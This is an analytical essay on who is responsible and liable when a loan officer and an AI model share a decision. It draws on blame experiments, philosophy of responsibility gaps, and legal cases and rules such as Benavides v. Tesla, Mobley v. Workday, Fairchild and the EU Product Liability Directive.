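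Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles. When the AI told a human to make money and the human chose to hack accounts, the human's blame averaged 94, about 20 points more than the AI got for the same choice. The AI got about 26 for giving the instruction, roughly half of what a human got. So people blame an AI that appears to choose for itself, but they blame a human more for the same act.

These findings fit those of Nyilasy and colleagues better than they first seem to. In both sets of experiments, people put more blame on the party they saw as free to choose. They would probably put most of the blame on an officer who signs off on a score, but if the model refuses applicants without her, they might blame it more than her.

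People's judgments also depend on which parties they are asked to consider. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped safety tests, participants rated the developer about as causal as the AI. They rated the human user lower than before but hardly changed their rating of the AI. In the scenario where the AI chose to hack the accounts, even describing the AI as two components, a language model and a tool that carries out its plans, reduced the user's blame from 50 to 28, although the user had done exactly the same thing in both versions.

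Other studies have had mixed results. In 2020 Awad and colleagues reported how people assigned blame for fatal crashes in cars that a person and a machine drove together. When only one of them made an error, people blamed that one more, but when both did, they blamed the human driver more than the car. Carro and Lagnado cite two other studies of automated vehicles, from 2021 and 2025, in which people blamed the system more. They also cite a healthcare study in which both received similar blame, and an agricultural study in which a robot received less blame than a person or a company for the same decision. No single one of these studies is a sound basis for predicting how a jury would divide the blame for a loan.

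### Mock jurors and radiologists

The experiments closest to a legal judgment concern doctors. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 people considered a malpractice case against a radiologist who had missed something on a scan. AZmed's *ai radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a post from a company that sells AI radiology software, gives the share of participants who found the radiologist liable.

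| What the radiologist missed | AI missed it too | AI found it |
|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 50.0% | 72.9% |
| Lung cancer | 63.5% | 78.7% |

Within each pair, the radiologist made the same mistake and the patient suffered the same harm. The radiologist's defence was stronger when the AI system had made the same mistake and weaker when it had caught the mistake.

AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that jurors who knew the AI's error rates were more lenient towards a radiologist who had disagreed with it. In the brain bleed case, AZmed writes, the share finding the radiologist liable fell from 72.9% to 48.8% among jurors who learned that half of the system's alerts were false alarms. This makes sense because an alert from such a system is weaker evidence, so dismissing it is more reasonable, as it would also be by Douer and Meyer's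 measure.

In a 2026 follow-up study, jurors considered a case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. According to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% of jurors found the radiologist at fault for reading the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, but only 53% did if the radiologist had read it twice. The second reading did not help the patient, but it may have convinced jurors that the radiologist had taken care, which is fair to consider when judging negligence. AJMC (2026) notes that the study cannot predict real verdicts, and that nobody yet knows whether a second reading would protect a radiologist when the AI also misses the problem.

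*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an earlier experiment, on treatment instead of scans, in which 2,000 American adults judged a physician who accepted or rejected an AI system's advice and then harmed a patient. American experiments suggest that lay jurors are more likely to hold physicians liable for rejecting AI advice, according to *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026). Legal scholars had expected doctors to face more liability for following unusual advice from AI. Tacconelli and colleagues also point out that court-appointed experts determine liability in some legal systems, so results about American jurors may not apply there.

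If loan officers expect similar treatment, they have a good reason to agree with the model, because following it would lower their measured contribution and might also protect them if something goes wrong. When the score is wrong, the applicant needs the officer to disagree with it, but the officer would bear the risk of doing so.

### Causal share, blame and liability

An officer can have almost no causal share and still get most of the blame. Suppose she has the final say, agrees with the model on 99% of files and refuses our applicant on its advice. Her causal share is 0.08 by the entropy measure. If this case resembles those in the experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues, observers might give her at least 60 out of 100 points of blame, which would make her a likely moral crumple zone.

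But those observers have a point, because by Chockler and Halpern's measure her degree of responsibility is 1. If she had approved the man, he would have had his loan. The entropy measure describes how much she usually adds to what the model would have done anyway, while Chockler and Halpern's describes what her choice could have changed in this case. She could have prevented this refusal even if she adds very little over a year.

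A court cannot determine from either number how much she, the bank or the vendor should pay. Someone who took reasonable care may owe nothing in negligence despite making a large causal contribution, and an employer may have to pay for an employee's wrong without having contributed to it. Courts that divide liability by percentages of fault must still judge how badly each party behaved, which none of these formulas measures by itself.

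The model's share also has to be assigned to someone, because a model cannot pay. If the officer's share is 0.08, somebody has to divide the other 0.92 among the vendor that trained the model, the bank that chose it and perhaps the firm that supplied the data. The measure contains no information about any of them.

Surveys of blame would not fill the gap, because people's answers depend on which culprits the researchers list, how they describe the AI, and whether they mention its error rate. They may also change over time. Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers behind the radiology experiments, says in Penn State's *how ai integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that people's perception of AI and its effect on human liability "is evolving quickly along with the technology". Two applicants with identical complaints should not get different compensation because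 public opinion shifted between their hearings.

The measures are more useful as evidence about how a bank works. If its officers' share is close to zero over thousands of files, a regulator has reason to doubt that a human really decides, but the share could also be low because the model is nearly always right. Planting files with deliberately wrong scores would help to distinguish the two explanations.

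## Does equal partnership leave nobody responsible?

A formula can divide responsibility for the loan refusal only if somebody has some to divide. The worry about equal partnership is that nobody does, and it rests on a short argument:

1. A person is responsible for a decision only if she could control it and understand what she was doing.
2. In an equal partnership, no human had that control over the outcome.
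3. The model cannot be responsible either.

If all this is true, nobody is responsible for refusing the man his loan. Philosophers call this a *responsibility gap*, a case where someone ought to answer for a harm but it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible.

### From many hands to learning machines

Much of this debate goes back to *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), which starts from ordinary machines. If you use a candle properly and burn your house down, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The difference is control, which you have when you know what a device will do, either from an operating manual or, in the case of candles, from common knowledge.

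Machines that keep learning after they are sold disrupt this arrangement. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. It learns by trial and error, so it has to make some mistakes. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such machines to be responsible for what they do, and that society must either give them up, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap in responsibility.

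The loan case differs from the lift. If the bank's model stays fixed after installation, the bank can test it beforehand and expect much the same behaviour later. Matthias also considers whether an expert could check every result of a system that diagnoses lung cancer, and dismisses the idea because the system is meant for places that have no expert. An equal partnership does have an expert, the loan officer, so the argument needs the further claim that sharing power with a machine takes away her control as well.

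In the problem of many hands, people have control but each has only a little, whereas in a responsibility gap some of the control has passed to the machine. The problem of many hands is older and can arise without a learning machine, as the Therac-25 overdoses showed. *Uncovering the gap* argues that the distinction disappears once we decide what sort of agent an AI system is, because either individual responsibility gaps are cases of many hands or we have to accept that a collective can be responsible. For instance, if the bank's model is only a tool, then only the people at the bank and the vendor could be responsible, and the difficulty is choosing among them.

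### Answering for what you did not control

The premise that responsibility requires control is most convincing when applied to blame. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* gives the example of a driver whose car loses a wheel. She is blameless if she was driving responsibly, had the car checked regularly and could not have foreseen the fault. An officer who used a score carefully and had no reason to doubt it has much the same excuse.

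But people often have to answer for things they did not control. Employers are vicariously liable for their employees' wrongs, and parents, owners and officials have duties that come with their position.

A defender of the argument can correctly reply that vicarious liability is only a legal device for getting victims paid, and that it does not cover a model's errors. But this reply defends the premise only as a claim about blame, because a person can be accountable for a decision without having controlled it. For example, a manager who joined the bank last week can reopen the file of a man the bank refused last month.

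Matthias does not separate these meanings. He describes a responsible person as someone who should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked, or as someone who is a proper target of resentment, gratitude, censure or praise, and he requires control for both. But it is not obviously unfair to ask someone about what she could not control, even though it would be unfair to resent her for it.

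### Who set the goal, and who can stop the machine

The claim that no human had control could mean that nobody working on the applicant's file had control, or that nobody at all did. Under the weighted formula, the officer could not get the applicant his loan, but the managers who chose the weights could have chosen different ones.

Nyholm (2017) develops this objection in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* with the example of an adult and a child who rob a bank together. The child holds the gun and carries out most of the robbery, but the adult planned it, supervises it and would step in if necessary. We hold the adult responsible. A self-driving car is in a similar position to the child. It pursues goals and follows rules, but people chose the goals, and they can take over, stop the car or change its software. Nyholm argues that people and machine form a hierarchy with people at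 the top, however much of the work the machine does.

Unpredictability alone does not remove responsibility. If you knowingly use a dangerous device that runs on a randomising algorithm, you are responsible for the harm it causes, even though you cannot predict what it will do.

The objection is quite strong in the bank's case. The officer and the model may be equal to each other, but not to the bank, which gave them their votes and can take them away. The managers could reply that they controlled a policy and knew nothing about this man, and that fairly limits what they answer for. They can defend or change the voting rule and have his file reopened, but nobody can accuse them of misjudging him personally.

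The objection also leaves open which people are responsible. Nyholm contrasts two crashes in 2016. Google accepted some responsibility after one of its self-driving cars hit a bus. After a man died in a Tesla on autopilot, Tesla said that the customer was "always in control and responsible". In such cases, Nyholm suggests asking who supervises the machine, who can start or stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to monitor it and who broadly understands how it works. In the loan case, the bank can stop the model and monitor its results, and the vendor understands it best. The officer, who has to face the applicant, may meet none of these criteria.

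Nyholm was writing about cars and military robots, and the argument is harder to apply to the AI agents of 2026. Setting a goal gives people less control when the goal is broad and the agent chooses the steps. If a bank tells an agent to reduce defaults, the agent might stop lending to the self-employed, which the bank never decided to do. The power to stop the agent is useful only if someone notices the problem, and the agent could process a day's applications before anyone reads the first. The power to change the agent may belong to a different company. The people at the top still have formal authority, but they may not have much real authority.

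For lending, the argument probably still holds. The bank chose to use the agent, can withdraw it, and can reverse a refusal, whereas nobody can reverse a fatal crash. The argument would fail for an agent that people could neither stop nor correct, and Nyholm accepts that real responsibility gaps could appear with such an agent. Even then, whoever released the agent would have to answer for releasing it. Matthias similarly concedes that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings, but treats this as separate from responsibility for the particular delay.

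### Whether the model could share responsibility

*Instrumental Robots* notes that most authors in this debate assume current AI is not a moral agent and therefore cannot be morally responsible. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, likewise assumes that only humans can be responsible agents.

Some apparent disagreement is only about words. Dignum (2017), in *Responsible Autonomy*, calls an algorithm responsible but not accountable when it directly causes a result it cannot answer for. She contrasts this with chief executives who have claimed to be accountable for their companies' decisions but not responsible for possible fraud. An algorithm that is responsible in her sense has causal responsibility, which is consistent with the argument for a gap.

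*Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* describes a bolder proposal by Christian List, who argues that some AI systems may plausibly be treated like group agents and given a form of moral and legal responsibility. Courts fine companies, which have no feelings either, but a company has assets to pay the fine and directors who have reason to prevent another one. The bank's model has no assets or directors. If a law required someone to put up money on the model's behalf, that person or an insurer would be paying.

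*Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems* reports the common view that AI cannot be responsible because it lacks intentions and praise or blame would mean nothing to it. This matters because, according to *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, we hold each other responsible partly to communicate our demands and improve future behaviour, which works only if the other party can hear, understand and respond.

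Nyholm defines a responsible agent as one that can understand criticism and defend or alter its actions on principle, and excludes self-driving cars because they cannot discuss their reasons. This barrier is less clear for current language models, which can take an objection to a loan refusal, argue about it and produce a different recommendation. People disagree about whether this involves understanding, and a fluent defence may have little to do with what produced the refusal. The model also faces no consequences if its defence is poor. The case against holding it responsible therefore now depends more on this lack of consequences than on an inability to discuss its reasons.

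Even if the model did count as responsible, everyone else responsible for the decision would remain so, just as having an accomplice does not excuse a person who commits a crime.

### Too many people to answer, or no gap at all

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that harm from AI leaves us with too many responsible people. The argument uses *strict moral answerability*, the view that a person has to answer for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if she did nothing wrong.

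The main example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a careful lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. It would be callous to call it bad luck and drive on. The parents may ask him what happened, and he owes them an answer, even if it is only that he did his best and could not have prevented it. Kiener supports this with John Gardner's idea that a reason does not disappear when we fail to act on it. A parent who fails to take the children to the beach today has a reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. The driver had an obligation to prevent accidents, and once one has happened, answering for it is part of the next best thing he can do.

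Kiener presents this as the best explanation of our reactions, not a proof. Other philosophers disagree. David Shoemaker, for example, holds that the driver is not morally answerable, because the accident does not reflect any of the driver's judgments.

If the view is right, then everyone who contributed to an AI system's mistake and had a duty to guard against it has to answer. In a car crash, that could include the software engineers, the testers, the safety consultants and the person in the car. How they contributed affects the result less than one might expect:

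| How the bank refuses the man | What follows on Kiener's view |
|---|---|
| Either party can refuse alone, and both do | The officer is fully answerable, and so are the people whose work produced the model's refusal |
| The bank refuses only if both do, and both do | All of them are still answerable, though perhaps less urgently |
| The model refuses him first, and the officer would have refused him if she had seen the file | Only the people behind the model are answerable, because her refusal never happened |

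Kiener draws on Michael Zimmerman's point that responsibility is not a pie, and sharing it among more people does not leave each with less. The officer cannot defend a careless refusal by pointing out that the model refused too.

With so many people answerable, we cannot in practice question them all, and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. One way out is for someone to volunteer. In *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, Kiener had already asked whether people could take responsibility for harm from AI simply by declaring it. Critics object that a declaration cannot create responsibility from nothing. But if the volunteer was answerable all along, she only has to give others permission to single her out.

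A bank can arrange this in advance by naming a senior manager who answers for the lending system. Expecting a junior officer to volunteer to take responsibility after a complaint would be much less fair, since it could make her a moral crumple zone. The dilemma also seems less severe in a bank than on the road, because the applicant can ask one organisation, which can collect the answers from its staff and its vendor.

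A more serious limit of this view is that answerability gives the man only an explanation and perhaps an apology. Kiener suggests that a fair system of answering might leave little need for blame, except where an inquiry finds fault. That may be true, but the man still wants his loan. Accountability also includes correction and compensation, and he could get a sincere answer without either.

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that technology creates no responsibility gap, and describes moral responsibility as a flexible process that can accommodate new kinds of technology. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises his argument in two cases. If we can trace the harm to people, we can hold them responsible and there is no gap. If we cannot, and the machine is not a fitting target either, then there is no fitting target and the demand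 to hold someone responsible was mistaken.

The part about tracing harm to people is hard to dispute. The other part works for blame, since there is no point in resenting someone who does not exist, but it works badly for the rest of accountability. The man still has a claim to have a wrong refusal corrected, even if there is nobody it would make sense to resent.

### A second loan officer in place of the model

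A thought experiment can isolate what equal partnership contributes to the problem, which none of these replies does. Suppose the bank lends only if both the officer and the model approve, and the officer approves the man but the model refuses him. Then suppose that a second loan officer with the same vote takes the model's place and also refuses him.

There is no gap in this case, so equality does not cause it. The bank can ask the second officer for her reasons and discipline her if she was careless. If a court finds that she wronged the man, it can order her to pay, and the bank too. Hiring committees and panels of judges regularly share decisions in this way. It can be difficult to find out who said what, but few people would conclude that nobody was responsible.

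We can then make the second officer more like the model, one change at a time. Suppose first that she has a good record but works by instinct, keeps no notes and cannot explain her refusals. The man no longer gets an explanation, but she can still look at his payslips, admit a mistake and change her vote. The managers have to justify giving a veto to someone who cannot say why she uses it.

Suppose she has her reasons again, but no penalty affects her because she has no savings and doesn't mind being dismissed. This makes little difference to the man, because the bank would probably have paid him anyway. It matters more to future applicants, since she has less incentive to be careful and the managers have to check her work more often.

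Suppose instead that, like the child in the robbery, she has no idea what a refusal means to anyone. Blaming her would be pointless, and any blame should go to the people who gave her a vote. Her vote still counts as much as her colleague's even though, unlike her colleague, she can't be responsible for how she uses it.

Finally, suppose she is an ordinary, thoughtful person supplied by an outside agency, which trains her by a secret method and can change her instructions overnight. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) calls relationships with AI "layered" because the provider shapes what the system does. In her case, the bank and the agency can blame each other, and the agency holds the evidence. This is the same vendor problem as in the loan case, even though no machine is involved.

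The experiment also works in reverse. Keep the model and remove the equality, by giving the first officer the final say:

| Other party | The first officer has the final say | Both must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Second officer | The first officer can explain and reverse a refusal | Whoever refused can explain it and change her mind |
| Model | The first officer can reverse a refusal but may be unable to explain the score | If only the model refused, nobody working on the file may be able to explain or reverse it |

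The vendor's secrecy and the unexplained score are also present in the hierarchy, so equality did not cause them. Equality does remove the officer's power to approve the man. This matters less with two human officers, because at least one of them thought refusing him was right and can be asked to defend that view. With the model, the only person who read his file may have wanted to lend to him. The same problem arises when a model refuses people by itself under triage, so the problem is that no person made or adopted the judgment. A bank can fix this by giving someone the power to reopen a refusal, while keeping equal votes for routine cases.

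### What is left of the argument

The argument succeeds only if "responsible" means "deserving blame" throughout, and even then only in some cases. Suppose the vendor tested the model properly, the bank checked it, and the officer read the file, but the man was still refused a loan because of a fault nobody could have foreseen. Nobody deserves blame, but this could also happen under a hierarchy or with two careful human officers. Kiener also points out that a responsibility gap exists only where responsibility is needed but absent. Nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, and nothing is missing there. The man needs an explanation and a new decision, and the bank can provide both even if nobody is to blame.

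A more common situation is probably that somebody was careless but the man cannot prove it, because the vendor has the training records and the bank has the test results and the logs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to work out afterwards who was responsible. Equal partnership can add to this difficulty when the officer and the model influence each other over a long exchange. Outsiders cannot distinguish a fault that nobody can prove from no fault, so a company that has never investigated could find the idea of a responsibility gap rather convenient. Better records and a duty to disclose them would help, but not in a case where everyone really was careful.

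Someone still has to bear the loss in that case. Under negligence law, if nobody was at fault, it stays with the applicant, who had less control over the decision than anyone else involved. Matthias observes that societies already use taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. Legislators could do something similar for harm from shared decisions, or make the bank or the vendor pay regardless of fault. Either way, they would not first have to settle whether the officer or the model had decided.

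## Liability rules that do not ask who decided

Courts can compensate a victim without settling whose decision caused the harm. They have done so after car crashes and industrial disease, and legislators have added rules for defective products and schemes that pay regardless of fault. To compare these methods, suppose that the refusal cost the loan applicant £100,000 because a house purchase fell through, and that the law lets him claim for it. English negligence law often would not allow such a claim, because the loss is purely economic.

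### Dividing the fault: the Tesla verdict

Under *comparative fault*, a court assigns each party at fault a percentage of the responsibility and divides the damages in the same proportions. A Florida jury did this in Benavides v. Tesla, a case about a driver and an automated system.

On April 25, 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo at about 62 mph, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The car had Autopilot, which helps with steering and speed but requires the driver to watch the road. McGee had dropped his phone and was looking for it. The crash killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

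McGee had the final say, since he could steer or brake at any time, and Tesla argued that he was to blame. The court largely rejected that argument before the trial, in an opinion described in Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla. According to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), the plaintiffs mainly argued that Tesla had not restricted Autopilot to the roads it was designed for and had not done enough to keep drivers attentive. In the criminal case after the Uber crash in Tempe, by contrast, all the responsibility fell on the driver, who also had the final say.

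*Tesla Argues It Deserves a New Florida Trial* puts the verdict at $329 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant and are added to compensation. Tesla's 33% share of the remaining $129 million in compensation is about $42.6 million. Under the comparative fault rule in Florida Senate's *2025 Florida Statutes* (2025), each party owes only its percentage of the compensation, and a defendant can have part of the fault allocated to someone outside the lawsuit. HPY Law's *How Settlement Credits Work* explains that the rule covers product liability as well as negligence. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, so for the other $86.4 million they could collect only what he had agreed to pay.

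The jury's percentages did not reduce the punitive damages, which make up more than four-fifths of what Tesla owes. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed. Electrek reports that Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. That cut would lower Tesla's total from about $243 million to about $170 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's page on the appeal, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists it as pending.

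Tesla's case is stronger than it looks from the percentages. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which the Chamber filed with three other business groups, points out that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's driver assistance. It argues that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that a car designed to brake for hazards outside its lane might also brake for ones that aren't there and cause a rear-end collision. The brief warns that manufacturers may leave out new safety features if they must pay for such crashes.

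The jury already accounted for McGee's recklessness under comparative fault by assigning him two-thirds of the responsibility. But a company owes a share of the damages only if its product was defective, which is the issue on appeal.

The method also depends on who the victim is. As Marquette Law School notes, most people who die in Autopilot crashes are the drivers themselves, and in most American states a driver with 67% of the fault would collect nothing. The loan applicant is in the same position as the bystanders in Key Largo. He supplied accurate information, so a court would have no reason to assign him any fault.

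### When one party cannot pay

Suppose the refusal cost the applicant £100,000, and a court puts 30% of the fault on the officer, 20% on the bank and 50% on the vendor, which has since become insolvent. If each owes only its own share, the applicant can collect £30,000 from the officer and £20,000 from the bank, but he loses the other £50,000. Under *joint and several liability*, each is liable for the whole loss, so he can collect the full £100,000 from the officer or the bank.

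In practice he would sue the bank, because few loan officers have that much money. The bank is also vicariously liable for the officer's carelessness, so even if each party owes only its own share, the bank pays £50,000 for its own 20% and her 30%. Under joint and several liability, the bank also pays the vendor's £50,000 and can't recover it, because the vendor is insolvent.

English law generally makes wrongdoers jointly and severally liable when they cause the same damage. The Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 lets the one who pays recover a fair share from the others. The bank might even be able to claim from its own officer. In Lister v Romford Ice (1957), the House of Lords allowed an employer to recover from its lorry driver the damages it had paid because of his carelessness, though employers rarely use this right.

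If the vendor is insolvent, either the bank or the applicant has to bear the loss, and the bank had more chance to prevent it. The bank chose the vendor and could have checked its finances or required it to carry insurance, whereas the applicant may not have known that the vendor existed. The rule can still seem unfair to a bank that has 20% of the fault and pays everything, and it leads claimants to pursue any wealthy company with even a small share of the fault. A vendor with few assets also has less reason to be careful if its customers end up paying for its mistakes.

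Some mock jurors in the study by Nguyen and colleagues gave the model a percentage. If a court gave the model 40% and each party owed only its own share, the applicant would lose £40,000, because nobody would owe the model's part. The court has to divide the full 100% among people and organisations.

### When nobody can prove the cause

Joint and several liability helps only if the applicant can show that a party's fault contributed to the refusal. British judges faced a harder version of this problem with mesothelioma, a deadly cancer caused by asbestos. Many victims had worked for several employers that had each carelessly exposed them to asbestos. Doctors could not determine whose asbestos had caused the disease, so each employer could argue that another employer's probably had.

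In Fairchild v Glenhaven (2002), the House of Lords relaxed the but-for test for these victims. An employer was liable if it had carelessly and materially increased the worker's risk of getting the disease. Four years later, in Barker v Corus, the judges limited each employer's liability to its share of that risk. In an example from Chiodo and colleagues, an employer responsible for 30% of the exposure time would pay 30% of the damages.

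After Barker, victims bore the shares of employers that had gone out of business. Parliament reversed this within months for mesothelioma. Under the Compensation Act 2006, a victim of that disease can recover full compensation from one responsible employer, which can then claim contributions from the others. The Act doesn't cover other diseases, so in Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks (2016) the Court of Appeal applied Barker to lung cancer. It held six employers liable only for their shares of the exposure, which totaled about 35%.

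Chiodo and colleagues suggest that judges could draw on these cases when a human and a machine have gone back and forth so often that nobody can tell which contribution led to the harm. A company could then be liable for materially increasing the risk, for example by failing to train the human, overworking her or using badly biased training data. This is meant to stop courts from scapegoating her just because her part is the easiest to identify. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that academics have criticised the asbestos judgments for relying on public policy instead of legal principle.

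The proposal would help in some cases, but the analogy is imperfect because the careless employers in Fairchild had all exposed the worker to the same substance. In Wilsher v Essex (1988), a hospital had carelessly given a premature baby too much oxygen, which was one of several possible causes of his blindness. The House of Lords held that adding one more possible cause was not enough to prove causation, and the judges in Fairchild approved that result. A tired officer, a biased dataset and a badly chosen cut-off are different kinds of cause, so an English judge might well treat the loan case like Wilsher.

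The shares would also be hard to calculate. Judges can compare years of exposure to asbestos, but they have no common unit for measuring an officer's tiredness and a vendor's faulty records.

Another difference is that no employer could have recorded which fibre caused the cancer, but a bank or a vendor can keep logs. Suppose the vendor's carelessness caused the whole £100,000 loss, and a complete log would prove it. Without the log, a court that applied Barker and put the vendor's share of the risk at half would order it to pay £50,000, so the vendor would save £50,000 by not keeping records. Full liability, as under the 2006 Act, removes most of that advantage, and so would a rule that presumes the worst against a company that should have kept a log and did not.

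### Making the organisation pay

The bank's vicarious liability for its officer does little to help the applicant if the officer rated him a good risk and the formula overruled her. He would need to show that the bank itself or the vendor was at fault, and each might try to blame the model.

California's AB 316, codified in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California Statutes*.

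AB 316 does not make anyone liable by itself. The victim still has to prove negligence or another wrong, and defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other parties' fault. The forbidden argument may be hard to separate from the permitted ones. The bank cannot argue that the model acted on its own, but it can argue that no reasonable bank could have foreseen what the model did, and its lawyers could use much the same facts for both. The permitted argument at least raises questions about how the bank tested the model.

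In Mobley v. Workday, the plaintiffs want to hold the software vendor liable for hiring decisions as the employers' *agent*, meaning someone who acts on another's behalf. *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) describes how Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's screening software. He got none of them and was often rejected within minutes. In 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

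Federal discrimination laws cover an employer's agents as well as the employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let part of the case proceed on that basis, because the software allegedly took part in hiring decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. By contrast, a company that sells spreadsheet software would not become an agent if an employer used the software to filter out everyone over forty.

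Many hiring tools only make recommendations. For these, Chang argues, the vendor is an agent if recruiters almost never override the tool, even though they are formally free to. This resembles the EU court's reasoning about SCHUFA's credit scores. Chang's test brings back part of the question of who decided, because a court has to find out how much weight recruiters gave the output. But the court does not have to choose one decider, since the employer and the vendor can both be liable.

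In filings of November 10, 2026, Workday called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It argues that recruiters at each employer chose whom to reject, so a court could judge its role only job by job. It also argues that applicants had the same experience, rejection or silence, whether or not the employer had switched on a disputed feature (112 had and nearly 500 had not). Rejection rates would make this comparison more informative, since most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing anyway.

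The case began in 2023 but is still at an early stage. In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the discrimination claims (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). According to FMG Law, she let disability claims proceed on the theory that the software may rely on signs such as employment gaps, which can result from illness. In March 2027 she will hear arguments on whether applicants can sue as a group. No court has yet found that the software discriminated or that Workday was an agent.

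The agent theory might not apply to the vendor in the loan case, where the bank runs the model on its own systems and chose the weights in the formula. Chang excludes a developer who publishes a model that an employer deploys by itself, because the employer has delegated nothing to the developer. A commercial vendor that configures and updates the model for the bank would fall somewhere between that developer and one to whom the employer has clearly delegated work.

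Chang argues that such liability would not cripple the software industry, as vendors may object, because staffing agencies have faced it for decades and survived, and because vendors and employers can reallocate the cost by contract. But a vendor powerful enough to make every customer promise to cover its legal costs pays for none of its mistakes and has less reason to prevent them. In California, employment regulations from October 2025 already define an agent to include someone who performs an employer's traditional functions through an automated system.

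### Who holds the evidence

More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim against Workday. The company argues that for the overwhelming majority of them, there is no evidence that its AI features scored them. Applicants could hardly know whether they were scored, because any score would be in the employer's or Workday's records.

The organisation with the legal duty may not have the evidence either. Piernot's *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* describes how companies that build AI services into their systems often log the inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the instructions it received, the documents it retrieved or the thresholds that shaped the result. Several suppliers may control different parts of the process and change them at different times. A bank that tests its system in spring may be running a different one by autumn, and without a record of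 the changes it may be unable to tell which version refused an applicant.

This makes it hard for even an honest bank to fulfil a duty to explain. If the vendor hosts the model, the bank might have only the man's application and the number 30.

Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems will have to build in automatic logging, and deployers will have to keep the logs for at least six months. But deployers only have to keep logs under their own control, so this duty does not give the bank access to the vendor's logs. Six months is also short for a man who may not discover he had a claim until a year later.

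The bank could solve much of this in its contract with the vendor. For a joint decision, it would need a record of the model's version and score, the officer's rating and when she gave it, and the weights and cut-off in force that day. These records are small and would cost little to keep for several years. It is harder to keep old versions of the model available so that an expert can rerun the case, especially when a vendor regularly replaces them.

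A company may also have reasons not to preserve evidence. Marquette Law School notes that there were suggestions at the Benavides trial that Tesla had deleted crash data its cars would otherwise keep. Punishing a company after a trial for failing to preserve evidence helps only the few victims who get that far. A rule that counts missing evidence against the company could influence its conduct much earlier.

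### Product liability in the EU

The EU has adopted such a rule in its new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive, and member states have until the same date to bring their laws into line. Under the directive, software is a product, including AI systems and programs that run in the cloud. The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

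A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. The victim has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If he presents enough facts to make his claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting its trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

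- the manufacturer does not disclose the evidence
- the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm
- the harm resulted from an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use

Even outside these situations, the court presumes a defect or a causal link if the victim shows that it is likely but the technology's complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence, so a company is better off with good logs than without them, which is the reverse of the incentive under Barker.

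Under the directive, a manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes the victim just because someone else's act also contributed to the harm. Suppose that defective software misses a tumour and a radiologist carelessly agrees with it. The patient can claim her whole loss from the manufacturer, which may then try to recover part of it from the hospital. If a rule like this had governed the Tesla case, Tesla would have owed all $129 million in compensation, despite McGee's 67% share of the responsibility. The directive does not provide for punitive damages.

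The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of personal data files. Its preamble excludes claims for financial loss or discrimination alone, so the applicant who was refused a loan can recover nothing under the directive, however faulty the software was.

The AI Liability Directive, a second EU law that the European Commission proposed in 2022, might have helped him. It would have covered fault-based claims for other kinds of loss. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it that October.

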